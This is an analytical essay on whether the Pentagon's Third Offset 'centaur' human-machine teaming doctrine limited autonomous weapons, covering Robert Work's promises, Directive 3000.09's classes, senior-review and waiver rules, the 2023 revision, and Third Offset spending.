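# Did the Pentagon's Centaur Doctrine Limit Autonomous Weapons, or Did Autonomy Outgrow It?

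## What was centaur warfighting, and how is a weapon's autonomy described?

Centaur warfighting, which officials called human-machine teaming, is the idea that people and intelligent machines fight better as a team than either does alone. In 2015 the United States Defense Department made it the core of the Third Offset, a strategy of roughly 2014 to 2018 that sought a military edge over China and Russia through autonomy and artificial intelligence. Robert Work, who led the effort as deputy secretary of defense, also held that only people should decide when to use lethal force. People still dispute whether this doctrine ever limited autonomous weapons, which can pick their own targets, partly because officials, companies and critics use words like "autonomous" and "in the loop" to mean different things.

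### Why the Pentagon wanted a third offset

In Pentagon usage, an offset makes up for an opponent's strength without matching it tank for tank. Work (2015) described two earlier offsets in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank he had led until 2014. In the 1950s, the United States countered a larger Soviet army in Europe with small battlefield nuclear weapons. That threat stopped being believable once the Soviet Union had matched the American nuclear arsenal, so from the 1970s the Pentagon invested in guided munitions, which are conventional bombs and missiles that land almost exactly where they are aimed.

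Work reckoned that the United States then went about 25 years without a military equal. That period was ending because China and Russia were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided munitions. American war plans assume that forces can cross an ocean and win on arrival. An opponent with many accurate, long-range missiles can hit them on the way, which the Pentagon calls anti-access, and fight them on equal terms once they arrive, which it calls area denial. American forces would also face constant cyber attack and electronic warfare, meaning the jamming or deception of radios, radars and satellite navigation. Work's evidence came from eastern Ukraine, where Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that artillery found them within minutes of using the radio and that Russian jamming of GPS had made their drones fall.

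The Pentagon could not solve the problem simply by spending more. In *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Sadler (2016), a Navy captain, pointed to the F-35 fighter, which was seven years late and $163 billion over budget. The studies that Work had initiated, including one by the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside technical advisers, repeatedly identified artificial intelligence and autonomy as the answer.

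But commercial firms were driving that technology, so any country could have it. Work therefore thought the American advantage would come from people. He guessed that authoritarian governments distrust their own soldiers and would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions", while Americans who had grown up with computers and some freedom to improvise would get more out of the same machines. This reasoning justifies keeping people in the team only as long as they help it win.

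### The five building blocks and the centaur

Work listed five kinds of technology on which the strategy would rest, with examples of each:

1. Learning systems, for jobs that need faster reactions than a person has. Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence works out where an incoming rocket will land and holds its fire if the rocket will hit empty ground.
2. Human-machine collaboration, in which machines help people decide. The F-35 pilot's helmet gathers data from all around the aircraft into one picture.
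3. Assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics and heads-up displays for infantry. Work compared them to the lane-departure warning in a car.
4. Human-machine combat teaming, in which people fight alongside uncrewed vehicles. The Army's Apache helicopter already flew with the Gray Eagle drone.
5. Network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons, hardened against electronic warfare and cyber attack. The Pentagon was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb, to work without GPS.

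The term "centaur" came from chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and machines. Players call such a team of humans and computers a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, a CNAS press note, Scharre (2015) concluded that mixed teams were the best in chess and would also be the best in combat.

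Even Work did not apply the model everywhere. He said in November 2015 that a machine would have to respond at once to a cyber attack, jamming or a missile arriving at Mach 6, and Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* took his examples as cases that leave no time for a person to intervene. Much of the first building block thus fell outside the centaur idea from the start. The term has still outlived the strategy. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, uses it for teams that combine machine precision with a human grasp of the situation. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, think future teams will more likely consist of people directed by an artificial intelligence. They compare this arrangement to the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body.

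### Where the fifth block pointed

The fifth block is hard to reconcile with the others. When the human and machine halves of a centaur are in different places, a data link connects them, and Work expected the enemy to attack it. He gave an example of the blocks working together. Seven missiles fly at a group of warships. One climbs to watch the defences, detects something that is not in its library and reports it over the network. A learning machine proposes a response, and a human commander adjusts the next salvo. Without the network, the commander could not contribute. Work admitted that there was "a lot of skepticism" inside the department that anyone could perfect and protect such a network.

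A weapon that loses its link can stop or continue alone. Hardening may mean giving a weapon a tougher link or making it able to work without one. The Small Diameter Bomb is a mild case because GPS gives the bomb its position but doesn't choose the target, so without GPS the bomb still goes where somebody sent it. The same reasoning extends easily to the radio link, and Sadler applied it there within a year. He argued that learning machines would have to engage targets at increasing speed to stay ahead of an adversary, which reduces direct human control. He also argued that the danger of cyber intrusion through communications would push designers towards more autonomy and less reliance on them.

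Even the name of the block varied. Work introduced it as "semi-autonomous weapons" and, in a recap a few minutes later, called it "autonomous weapons". Brookings' *Technology and the “Third Offset” foster innovation*, an account of an event with Work in December 2016, uses "better autonomous weapons". The two terms mean different things in the Pentagon's rules, and the difference is important. Still, not much should be read into the inconsistent wording, because Work was hurrying through his recap and the Brookings phrase comes from someone else's summary.

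### The official classes

The rules are in Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012. Scharre (2023), a commentary on the directive's revision, notes that Scharre led the working group that drafted the original, so the best-known advocate of the centaur also played a large part in writing the rules. The current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and in June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review it. The directive's central definition, that of an autonomous weapon, is nearly the same as when Work spoke. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the only change to the 2012 wording was the removal of "human" before "operator". The new text defines an operator as a person.

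| Official class | What the operator does | Nearest informal label | Long-fielded example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | Human in the loop | AIM-120 air-to-air missile |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an attack | Human on the loop | Patriot air defence in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, with no supervision | Activates the weapon | Human out of the loop | Israel's Harpy drone (arguably) |

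The semi-autonomous class is broader than its name suggests. Software in such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon in the last stretch of its flight, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles such as the AIM-120, which American fighters have carried since 1991. The pilot launches it at an aircraft, and near the end of the flight the missile's own radar switches on and homes in on what it detects. The pilot controls what it hits through procedure, by firing so that the intended target is probably the only thing in the seeker's view when the radar switches on.

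An operator may also select a group of targets at once. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but "any tank of this model" does not, so a drone that hunts for one type of tank across a district, when nobody has picked out a formation, is classed as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition leaves open whether the swarm may search the area for them one by one, because the operator selected the formation but the drones would be deciding which tanks belonged to it.

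An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset in which a person can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The long-fielded examples are defences against missiles, which may come too fast or in too great numbers for a crew to approve each shot. The Army's Patriot has an automatic mode in which it fires unless the crew stops it.

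Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is the clearest older example of a weapon that operates without human supervision. It finds enemy radars by their emissions and attacks them. According to a Just Security article, it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon of this kind.

### Why the loop labels do not fit the classes

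Journalists, academics and officials mostly prefer the loop labels. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, a person "on the loop" can only stop one, and a person "out of the loop" can do neither. The 2023 directive contains none of these phrases. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous class and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one.

A semi-autonomous weapon does not need a person's approval for each attack. If a pilot chooses a group of four enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it, the missile may select which of the four to hit. The weapon is still semi-autonomous, even though the pilot was in the loop only at launch.

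The term "on the loop" is misleading in the other direction. Any weapon that selects its own targets while a person watches is officially an autonomous weapon, but the term suggests something between human control and autonomy. A military could therefore keep a promise to have a human on the loop while buying thousands of autonomous weapons.

The classes also depend on users' intentions, which nobody can see by inspecting the hardware. An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets by itself, whereas users of a semi-autonomous weapon *intend* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. They can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups, so on some measures they are autonomous weapons. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, which would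 make them operator-supervised, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which would make them semi-autonomous. The directive partly deals with such cases by counting a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous when officials decide whether it needs special approval. Outsiders, however, have to rely on what the maker or the military says about how people use it. When a United Nations report of 2021 described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, some analysts called the weapon fully autonomous, and its manufacturer disputed the description.

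None of the labels measures how well the person understands the machine. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. CNAS (2026) points out that people were in the loop both times, but automation had contributed to their failure to understand how the system worked.

A centaur can easily count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, as one of Work's own examples shows. According to Breaking Defense, he told journalists in November 2015 about a conversation with Paul Kaminski, a former head of Pentagon weapons buying, in which they imagined a fighter pilot using a set of knobs to give missions to four uncrewed wingmen. One mission would be to scan a sector of sky and launch at anything that did not return a friendly identification signal. This is clearly human-machine teaming, since the pilot is in command and the drones help. But the drones would also be autonomous weapons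 under the directive, because the pilot chooses the sector and the rule, and the drone selects the target. Work was thinking aloud, not describing a particular programme, but he evidently saw no conflict between teaming and this kind of autonomy.

### Three claims about the doctrine

One view is that the doctrine constrained autonomy. The Altius, for example, can reportedly do more on its own than its operators allow, and Just Security has observed that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. This view holds only if the restraint came from the Pentagon's commitments, not just from engineers' doubts about whether the machines were good enough.

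The opposing view is that the doctrine reassured people without constraining anything. Officials could talk about centaurs to promise human control to the public and allies, while the definitions allowed nearly any weapon the services wanted. If that is right, the Pentagon should have bought much the same weapons as it would have without the doctrine.

The last view is that the centaur doctrine constrained autonomy for a time, but autonomy then outgrew it. Its supporters can cite the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision describes "human in the loop" as current practice and anticipates systems in which artificial intelligence initiates actions while people monitor them. This view agrees with the first about the early years and with the second about the outcome, so it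 depends on whether the centaur doctrine ever really limited autonomy.

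## What limits did the Pentagon state, and which of them were rules?

The centaur doctrine could restrict autonomous weapons only if its leaders set a limit that the Pentagon had to follow. Robert Work announced a limit more than once, and its shortest version sounded absolute. The department's written rule, Directive 3000.09, was older than the doctrine and less strict about weapons that choose their own targets. It let the armed services build them if senior officials approved.

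### What Work promised

At the Washington Post's first "Securing Tomorrow" event in 2016, Work said, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. He repeated his exception for things that happen faster than a person can react, naming cyber operations and electronic warfare, and said the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" autonomous machines. He again expected authoritarian governments to delegate more, this time because weapons that act independently keep power in the hands of a few leaders.

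Work gave a fuller version on 5 December 2016 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. When the moderator asked for guidance on machines deciding when to shoot, Work restored the exception for missile defence that he had made in 2015, according to the transcript, Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016). The Navy's Aegis system, which ships use to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles, had had an automatic option since 1986 for attacks too large for a crew to handle. His example was 60 missiles arriving at two or three times the speed of sound. But whenever the decision to use lethal force was offensive, he said, "a human will make the decision", and the machine would carry it out.

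This answer shows that the promise covered only attacks. In defence, an automatic system could already shoot down an aircraft and kill its crew without anyone approving that particular shot.

At Brookings, Work also explained why he expected rivals to delegate more to machines. Soviet planners had wanted a "reconnaissance strike complex", a network joining sensors to long-range weapons, that would run automatically. American forces had built their networks around chat rooms, where pilots told one another what they had seen and what had worked. A Cold War Soviet plan is weak evidence about present-day Russia and weaker still about China, but the worry matters because a limit is hardest to keep when an opponent has gained by dropping it.

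A reporter then asked how the Pentagon could keep people from trusting a machine that was wrong. Work answered in part with a story from the Pacific war. Before an attack on the Japanese fleet in 1944, the commander of an American carrier's air group told his pilots to hit an aircraft carrier if they found one, otherwise a battleship, otherwise a heavy cruiser, and so on down to auxiliary ships. Work said the Pentagon would give autonomous machines this kind of list. The machine would go out and hit something on it, but a human would still be in control, he said, because a human had designated the targets and set the priorities.

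So Work was promising only that no machine would attack something nobody had told it to attack, not that a person would pick each ship. Many people who heard that the Pentagon would never delegate lethal authority probably expected the stronger promise, and his line about a human making every offensive decision encouraged them to.

### Speeches, memos and directives

Nothing obliged Work's successors to keep his promise. When he spoke at Brookings, a new administration was about to take office, and he expected it to choose its own priorities among the technologies the Third Offset had started.

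A written principle isn't necessarily a rule either. In 2021 the Pentagon sent out a memo with six tenets for building artificial intelligence responsibly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later asked officials on 10 military AI projects how they had applied the tenets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, although the tenets encourage such monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The review covered only 10 of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but the answers show that a memo leaves projects room to depart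 from its tenets.

A directive is stronger because it applies to the whole department and assigns duties to particular officials, who can be asked whether they carried them out. It is still internal policy, not law. The deputy secretary signs it, and a later one can replace it, as Kathleen Hicks did in January 2023. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive binds only the Pentagon, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in the use of armed drones.

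Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, signed the original directive on 21 November 2012, three years before Work's speeches about centaurs. The Department of Defense amended it in May 2017, but only to update office titles and references, so the rules Carter signed stayed in force throughout the Third Offset. Any limit the directive placed on a weapon in those years would probably have applied without a centaur doctrine.

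Even Work's exceptions match the 2012 directive, which excludes cyber operations and exempts two kinds of autonomous weapon from special approval: those that use electronic attack against equipment, and those that defend crewed ships and bases under human supervision. Only the promise about offensive force went further than the directive, and it was never added to the text.

### What "human judgment" requires

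Under both versions, the services must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human to make the decision, because the design only has to allow people to exercise judgment. That judgment may come from a commander who orders a mission hours earlier rather than an operator watching a screen, and it applies to the use of force as a whole, not necessarily to each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, stresses that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

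The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's environment. This argument has some merit, since a crew facing 60 missiles cannot consider each one as a pilot can consider a single building. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive also does not make clear who decides which level is appropriate. As a result, an outsider can hardly show that a weapon breaks the standard, which in practice means whatever the officials who approve weapons take it to mean.

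The 2023 Department of Defense text also sets requirements that are more exact than the standard. Testing must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's state and switch its functions on and off.

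Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes from the directive's limits on time and area that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without bounds. This is the closest thing in the directive to a flat prohibition, and it applies even to weapons that need no special approval. The commander decides how tight the bounds must be.

### Which weapons need senior review, and who signs

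The directive's other main instrument is senior review, in which top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 text, an official can find out whether a new weapon needs it by asking these questions:

1. Does the directive cover the weapon at all? It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones.
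2. Does the service intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, with no autonomous mode? If so, it is exempt.
3. Does it defend a base or vehicle with people in it against a sudden or massed attack, under an operator's supervision and aiming only at equipment? If so, it is exempt.
4. Does it defend an uncrewed vehicle or vessel on deployment, again under supervision and aiming only at equipment? If so, it is exempt.
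5. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does? If so, it is exempt.
6. Does an earlier senior approval already cover it, because it does not differ substantially from the approved weapon? If so, it needs no new one.

Any other autonomous weapon needs senior review. "Equipment" here means what the military calls "materiel", and Scharre's examples include aircraft and vehicles as well as rockets and missiles. The restriction therefore concerns the weapon's target, which may well have people inside. Exempt weapons must still meet the human-judgment standard, undergo testing and legal review, and go through the normal buying process.

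Three officials sign before formal development and three sign again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, sign at both stages. The third signer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. In 2012 the chairman signed instead of the vice chairman, and the third signer at both stages was a single under secretary, whose office the Pentagon split in 2018.

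Before development, the officials check the design and the plans. They must verify, for example, that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for the risk to things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the operators' training and controls let them exercise judgment, that the test results hold up under realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. The directive can stop a weapon at this point, because the flowchart in the 2023 text ends with an instruction not to develop or field the system if the officials refuse.

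The requirement for senior officials to sign takes effect fairly late. For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering the product. For others it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use and does not include tests, exercises or experiments. A service can therefore build an autonomous prototype and test it on a range before any of the senior officials has to sign.

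The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Work, who had promised not to delegate lethal authority, held that office for most of the Third Offset, so he could have exempted an autonomous weapon from the review. Scharre describes the waiver as effectively an escape clause. It lifts only the review requirements, because the human-judgment standard, the testing rules and the services' duty to hold legal reviews are in other parts of the directive. But it removes the step at which senior officials check that the service has complied with them.

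### What the 2023 revision changed

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibited no particular weapon system. He said so in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gave changes in technology and the world as reasons for the update, along with a more mundane one, that the department has to reissue its directives periodically. The core stayed the same, but several details moved:

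| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular formation, flight or flotilla, but not a type of target |
| Bounds on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Supervised defence of crewed bases and vehicles | Exempt if the weapon is on site or on board | Also exempt if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt |
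| Weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses its link | If semi-autonomous, must not select new targets | No such sentence |
| Who may request a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |
| Waiver of the legal review | Ruled out | No such exception in the waiver clause |

Some of the 2023 additions make senior review harder to miss. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, admits that the original didn't make clear how to start a review or whom to ask. The buying process also had no step at which a programme had to consider whether it needed one. The 2023 text adds the flowchart and tells programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. It also requires a new review when a service substantially changes an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment.

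The new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group brings together officials from policy, testing, law, acquisition and the Joint Staff. It advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and helps prepare the case. Horowitz stressed that senior officials still make the decision.

In 2012 the Pentagon required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle, if it lost contact with its operator, must not select targets that no authorised person had chosen. The 2023 text dropped this lost-link rule, which covered the situation that makes a centaur difficult to build. The practical effect is smaller than it looks. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to pick new targets once its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review. Under the 2012 text, a service could also have asked senior officials to approve such a drone. But designers now have to work out from the definitions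 what the weapon must not do when it loses contact, instead of following an explicit rule.

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, published the most detailed criticism with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It welcomed the new limit on area but objected mainly that the directive forbids no autonomous weapon outright. Even a weapon that selects people as targets can go ahead if senior officials approve, and in urgent cases they can skip the review. This criticism describes the directive correctly and is consistent with Horowitz's account. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on weapons that target people and on those that operate without meaningful human control. More than 70 countries supported a treaty combining prohibitions and rules, and the United States opposed negotiating one.

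The complaints about wording are more mixed. Human Rights Watch objected that the revision removed several uses of the word "control". At a briefing for civil society groups, a Pentagon official answered that people kept asking how control differed from judgment and that the text was cleaner without the word. Human Rights Watch also feared that a narrower definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out harm to bystanders when a weapon hits the right target. The new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which addresses much of that concern. Human Rights Watch and Scharre noticed that testing must now give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, where it once had to "ensure" that the weapon worked. The new phrase is weaker, although no test could ensure how complex software would behave in a war.

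The revision made the review harder to skip, but it also clarified how to get approval, which can speed up the development of autonomous weapons. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), experts read the revised text, which had grown from 15 pages to 24, as encouragement. If programme managers had been avoiding these weapons because they didn't know how to get one approved, confusion may have held them back more than the rule did.

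### Four weapons under the 2023 rules

If a soldier picks out a tank and fires a homing missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target and the software only steers. It therefore needs no senior review. A missile that locks on after launch, as the AIM-120 does, is also semi-autonomous if the person firing it does so in a way meant to ensure that it finds only the chosen target. A missile fired into a valley in the hope that it will find a tank is not semi-autonomous, since nobody has selected a target.

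The next example is a warship that sets its close-in defences to automatic. The system detects incoming missiles and shoots at them while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. It is an autonomous weapon because it selects the targets itself. It is exempt from senior review because an operator supervises it, it defends a crewed ship, it targets equipment, and the attack must be stopped quickly. The exemption would not apply if the Navy used the same system to hunt ships over the horizon. Using it to defend an uncrewed vessel required senior review under the 2012 text but is now exempt too. Scharre points out that this newer exemption does not require the attack to be sudden or massed.

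Suppose a drone operator marks a truck on a screen, and the drone follows the truck and strikes it, even if jamming cuts the radio link on the way. The directive's glossary lists this kind of terminal guidance onto a selected target as semi-autonomous. Losing the link doesn't change that, because the operator had already chosen the target. The strike is harder to classify if the truck drives under some trees and the drone emerges behind a different truck. If the software confused the two, the strike is an unintended engagement, which the testing rules are meant to make rare. If the designers meant the drone to attack the next truck it saw, it has an autonomous mode and must go to senior review.

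Finally, a drone that searches a district for one model of armoured vehicle counts as autonomous under the directive's definitions. Giving an operator a stop button would not exempt it from the required signatures, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. The directive permits the weapon if the service limits the search in time and area and obtains three officials' signatures before formal development and three before fielding.

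The machine in Work's story, which had a ranked list of ships, resembles this last drone. If a commander picked out a particular enemy fleet and the machine chose among its ships by priority, the weapon would be semi-autonomous, because the directive allows software to rank targets that a person has selected. If the machine searched an area of ocean for anything on the list, it would be autonomous. This distinction was less clear when Work told the story, because the 2012 text did not define "specific target group". Scharre says the term had caused considerable confusion and calls the new definition the most significant clarification in the revision. Work considered the machine to be under human control in either case, so his promise, as he explained it, did not rule out weapons that the Pentagon now puts through its strictest procedure.

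### Four tests of constraint

The Pentagon may never have wanted the weapons that a stated limit rules out, in which case keeping to the limit cost it nothing. Four tests help to distinguish a limit that changed decisions from one that only described them:

1. Officials refused or redesigned a programme, and the record gives human control as the reason.
2. A service wrote human consent into a weapon's requirements and gave up some performance for it.
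3. The limit survived when dropping it would have paid.
4. Immature technology, money, service preference and commanders' own wish for control do not explain the result.

A documented refusal to approve a weapon would be the clearest evidence that a limit was a rule, even if the limit later failed. But outsiders may never see one. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review, and when Human Rights Watch asked in 2023 whether any had gone through it, an official replied that he could not comment on individual systems. Managers who expect trouble with a review can also design a semi-autonomous weapon from the start, which leaves no refusal to record.

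Requirements can reveal that kind of restraint. A weapon that must wait for a person's consent needs a working link and an operator with time to look, and it will sometimes miss a target it could have hit alone. If a service knew this and required consent anyway, the limit had some force. A consent requirement that has no such drawbacks is much weaker evidence, because a service might include it just to make a weapon easier to sell to Congress or allies.

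Whether a limit lasts depends on what happens once keeping it becomes a military disadvantage. Jamming creates that disadvantage, and so do opponents who gain speed by delegating more to machines, as Work feared. His case for keeping people in the team is weakest where they slow it down.

The easiest test to neglect is whether something other than the doctrine explains the restraint. Just Security notes that militaries often keep weapons from acting alone because the technology is still unreliable, and such a restriction will disappear as the software improves. Commanders may also want control for its own sake. At Brookings, Work said that the services would always pick a commander who weighs a machine's advice over one who simply obeys it. If he was right, they would have done so without a doctrine. A service that trains pilots may prefer to keep them, and a tight budget can end an autonomous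 weapon program as easily as any other.

A weapon could pass all four tests and still be limited only because of the 2012 directive. Crediting the centaur doctrine requires evidence of restraint beyond what the directive required, such as a service insisting on human consent to each attack when it could have asked senior officials to approve an autonomous version.

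## Did the doctrine change what the Pentagon bought and designed from 2015 to 2022?

If the centaur doctrine restrained autonomous weapons more than Directive 3000.09 already did, it should have left some trace in what the Pentagon paid for while Robert Work was promoting it, and in the roles its programmes gave people. The sums were small for the Pentagon, and the projects Work chose to showcase the strategy were not weapons. Most weapons and prototypes of those years did keep a person in charge of choosing targets, but nearly every case has a more ordinary explanation than the doctrine.

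### What the Third Offset paid for

In February 2016 the Pentagon asked for $3.6 billion for the Third Offset in fiscal year 2017 and planned to spend $18 billion on it over five years, according to The Diplomat's *New US Defense Budget* (2016). Inside Defense, a trade newsletter, reported the same totals and added that more than $6 billion of the work was classified. Together the two accounts give this breakdown:

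| Area | Five-year plan |
|---|---|
| Countering anti-access and area-denial weapons | $3 billion |
| Submarines and undersea warfare | $3 billion |
| Human-machine collaboration and teaming | $3 billion |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | $1.7 billion |
| Guided munitions | $0.5 billion |
| Wargames and tests of new concepts | $0.5 billion |
| Classified work | Over $6 billion |

Human-machine teaming, the part of the strategy that gave the centaur doctrine its name, received about a sixth of the money. The Department of Defense's *FY2017 Budget Request Overview Book* (2016) puts the planned base budget for the same five years at $2.8 trillion, so teaming received roughly 0.1 percent of it.

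Even these figures probably overstate how much was new. A Pentagon spokeswoman told Inside Defense that the money for countering anti-access weapons included upgrades to existing weapons and additions to existing projects. Some of that money would surely have gone to the same weapons under another name. Katherine Blakeley, a budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, complained of a tendency to call anything high-tech part of the Third Offset. In CSBA's *DoD Is Setting up the Third Offset for the Next President*, she put the core of the strategy at only about $1 billion of a budget of more than $600 billion.

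In December 2015, Defense Daily's *DoD Pledges Roughly $13 Billion For Third Offset Strategy Wargaming, Experimentation* reported that Work planned to spend $12 billion to $15 billion in fiscal 2017 alone. The request two months later was for about a quarter of that. Blakeley gave the same range as a total for five years, so the earlier reports may have presented a five-year plan as a one-year plan.

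The fullest account of where the effort went is *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), which the RAND Corporation produced for the military's Joint History and Research Office. Much of the money it traces went through small offices that could move quickly. The budget of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for weapons the military already owns, grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. The office converted B-52 bombers into "arsenal planes", which would carry extra weapons for newer aircraft, and worked on shells fast enough to shoot down missiles cheaply. Ashton Carter had created the office in 2012, before the Third Offset, but the strategy boosted it.

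Another office, the Defense Innovation Unit, opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy from companies that didn't normally sell to the military. It found engineers who built a pair of small drones for the Navy SEALs. One blew open a door, and the other flew in and mapped the room, showing where people were before a SEAL entered. The contract cost $1.5 million. Raj Shah, who ran the unit, said that the Pentagon would have immediately rejected a multibillion-dollar proposal, and that the important thing was to show it could buy things in a new way.

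Work also put three demonstration projects under the panel of senior officials that steered the strategy. One used artificial intelligence to help analysts search satellite images for North Korean long-range missiles. Another set up a centre where the military and the intelligence agencies shared information on space operations. The third, Project Maven, used machine learning to process drone footage. All three helped people understand a situation sooner, and none was a weapon.

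The case that the doctrine changed purchases is strongest for software that helps analysts read images. Kathryn Harris, who worked with the panel, told RAND's researchers that the panel's briefing on Maven led to the creation of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. But such software doesn't test a promise about who decides to kill, and officials could use it to put the centaur idea into practice without settling how far a weapon may act alone.

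### What became of the strategy after 2017

The Third Offset strategy depended heavily on Work, who left in July 2017. His successor as deputy secretary, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the steering panel only once. The panel last met in mid-2018, and the working group beneath it also closed. Defense Secretary James Mattis told General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the Third Offset was a way to get new capabilities, not a strategy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?*, Mattis avoided the label but continued to promote innovation.

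Much of the Third Offset continued after the name fell out of use. The Strategic Capabilities Office and the Defense Innovation Unit both became permanent. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Trump administration's fiscal 2018 request raised research and development spending by about 14 percent, mostly for prototypes and late-stage development, and considered this consistent with the Third Offset. The 2018 National Defense Strategy treated China and Russia as rivals, named artificial intelligence and autonomy as particularly important technologies, and acknowledged that commercial firms were driving much of the progress. Robert Work regards that document as essentially the Third Offset.

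Gentile and colleagues largely agree with him about the ideas, though they say it is impossible to show a direct link. They also say the strategy did not, in its short life, produce a set of weapons that offset Chinese and Russian strength. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with people who ran the effort, so the favorable findings about ideas are easier to discount than the admission about weapons.

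The legacies they describe do not include a limit on machines' decisions. Selva worried that a later defense secretary might abandon or forget even the ideas in the 2018 strategy, because the department had not built them into its institutions. Work's unwritten promise about offensive force was even easier to abandon or forget.

### Who chose the targets

The services seldom publish a weapon's written requirements, so outsiders have to use how officials classified and described each system to infer whether those requirements included a role for a person.

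The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is close to what Work meant by a semi-autonomous weapon hardened against jamming. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, started it in 2009, before the Third Offset or the directive. An aircraft's crew chooses an enemy ship and launches the missile from far away. The missile then uses its own sensors to find that ship among others, relying less on GPS and data links than older missiles. The Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous because a person selects the target, so it needed no senior review.

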